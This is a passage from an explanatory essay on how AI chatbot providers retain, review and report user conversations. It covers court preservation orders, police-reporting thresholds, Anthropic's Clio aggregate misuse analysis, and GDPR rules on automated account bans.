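Personal users also have less control over human review. A business with customer-controlled keys can keep OpenAI's reviewers from reading its flagged conversations, and eligible businesses under Anthropic's 30-day rule can get a log of who opened their records. Personal users get neither option, but they can ask for a copy of their data and, in Europe, object to some uses of it. A provider can reject an objection on compelling grounds, and preventing serious crime would often qualify.

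A court can require a provider to keep data past its deletion period. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted. The order lasted until September. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. A provider that stores only a running total has little to hand over.

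### When providers tell the police

OpenAI's policy lets it share personal data with government authorities for several reasons. Some are narrow, such as a legal obligation, but one applies when OpenAI finds a violation of its terms "in our sole discretion". As written, this could include an attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that a small team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others, and may contact the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Someone who only tests jailbreaks would rarely meet that standard.

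A strict standard for reporting users to the police can miss real threats. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who, eight months later, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, in western Canada. OpenAI had considered telling the police but decided that the activity did not show a credible or imminent threat. After the shooting it loosened its criteria for contacting the police. Looser criteria will also lead to more reports about novelists and people who were only angry, and being reported to the police can harm them much more than losing an account.

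Child sexual abuse is an exception, because US law requires providers to report apparent abuse material they find. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse and has people check them, even for customers with zero data retention.

### Finding patterns without names

A provider can learn a lot about misuse without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) and has used the same idea in later safety work. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones, and a model then writes a title and description for each group. The system removes groups that come from too few accounts, and another model checks that the descriptions contain nothing private. An analyst sees only what remains, such as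 a group about debugging websites and its approximate size.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to write spam meant to improve websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so classifying each one separately would have given no reason to block any of them. Anthropic identified the network from the pattern the accounts shared and removed them.

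To remove the spam network's accounts, the company had to trace the pattern back to them. If it had deleted every link between the pattern and the accounts, it would still have known that the network existed and could have trained a classifier to recognise the prompts, but it could not have banned anyone. A provider can keep the link and restrict who may use it. This protects honest users from casual browsing by employees, but those users still have to trust the company's internal rules.

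The minimum group size also hides small attacks. With a minimum of 50 accounts, neither the 40 new accounts in the earlier example nor a single persistent prober would appear. Lowering the minimum would reveal more attackers but also make individual users easier to recognise. Aggregate analysis is therefore good for discovering what kind of misuse to look for, but stopping a particular person requires a record tied to an account.

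### May software ban someone by itself?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human review the decision, and can contest it.

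A brief refusal is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but a permanent ban might, at least for someone whose livelihood depends on the account. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a related case in which Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found their role hardly more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. The drivers lost their income, so they had a stronger case than most chatbot users would.

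Similarly, the EU data protection authorities' joint guidelines on automated decisions, adopted in 2018, require a human reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. Someone who approves whatever the classifier recommends doesn't meet this standard. The standard is in tension with the GDPR's rule that companies store as little data as possible for no longer than necessary, because a reviewer who has only a score can do little except agree with it.

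Passing a score to another company doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A similar argument could apply if a provider's software flagged an employee and the employer dismissed them mainly because of the flag. No court seems to have decided such a case yet.

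The volume of bans makes meaningful review difficult. At five minutes each, reviewing all 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would have taken 950,000 hours, or more than 900 people working full time for those six months. Most of the accounts were probably fake, with no individual behind them for the law to protect. A provider can limit review to the bans that people contest. At the same pace, the 398,000 appeals from that period would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 32 people working full time for six months.

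Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025. It now allows most automated decisions of this kind if people can challenge them and get a human to intervene. A chatbot company could comply by banning users first and reviewing the bans on appeal, as long as it keeps enough of the conversation to judge the appeal fairly.
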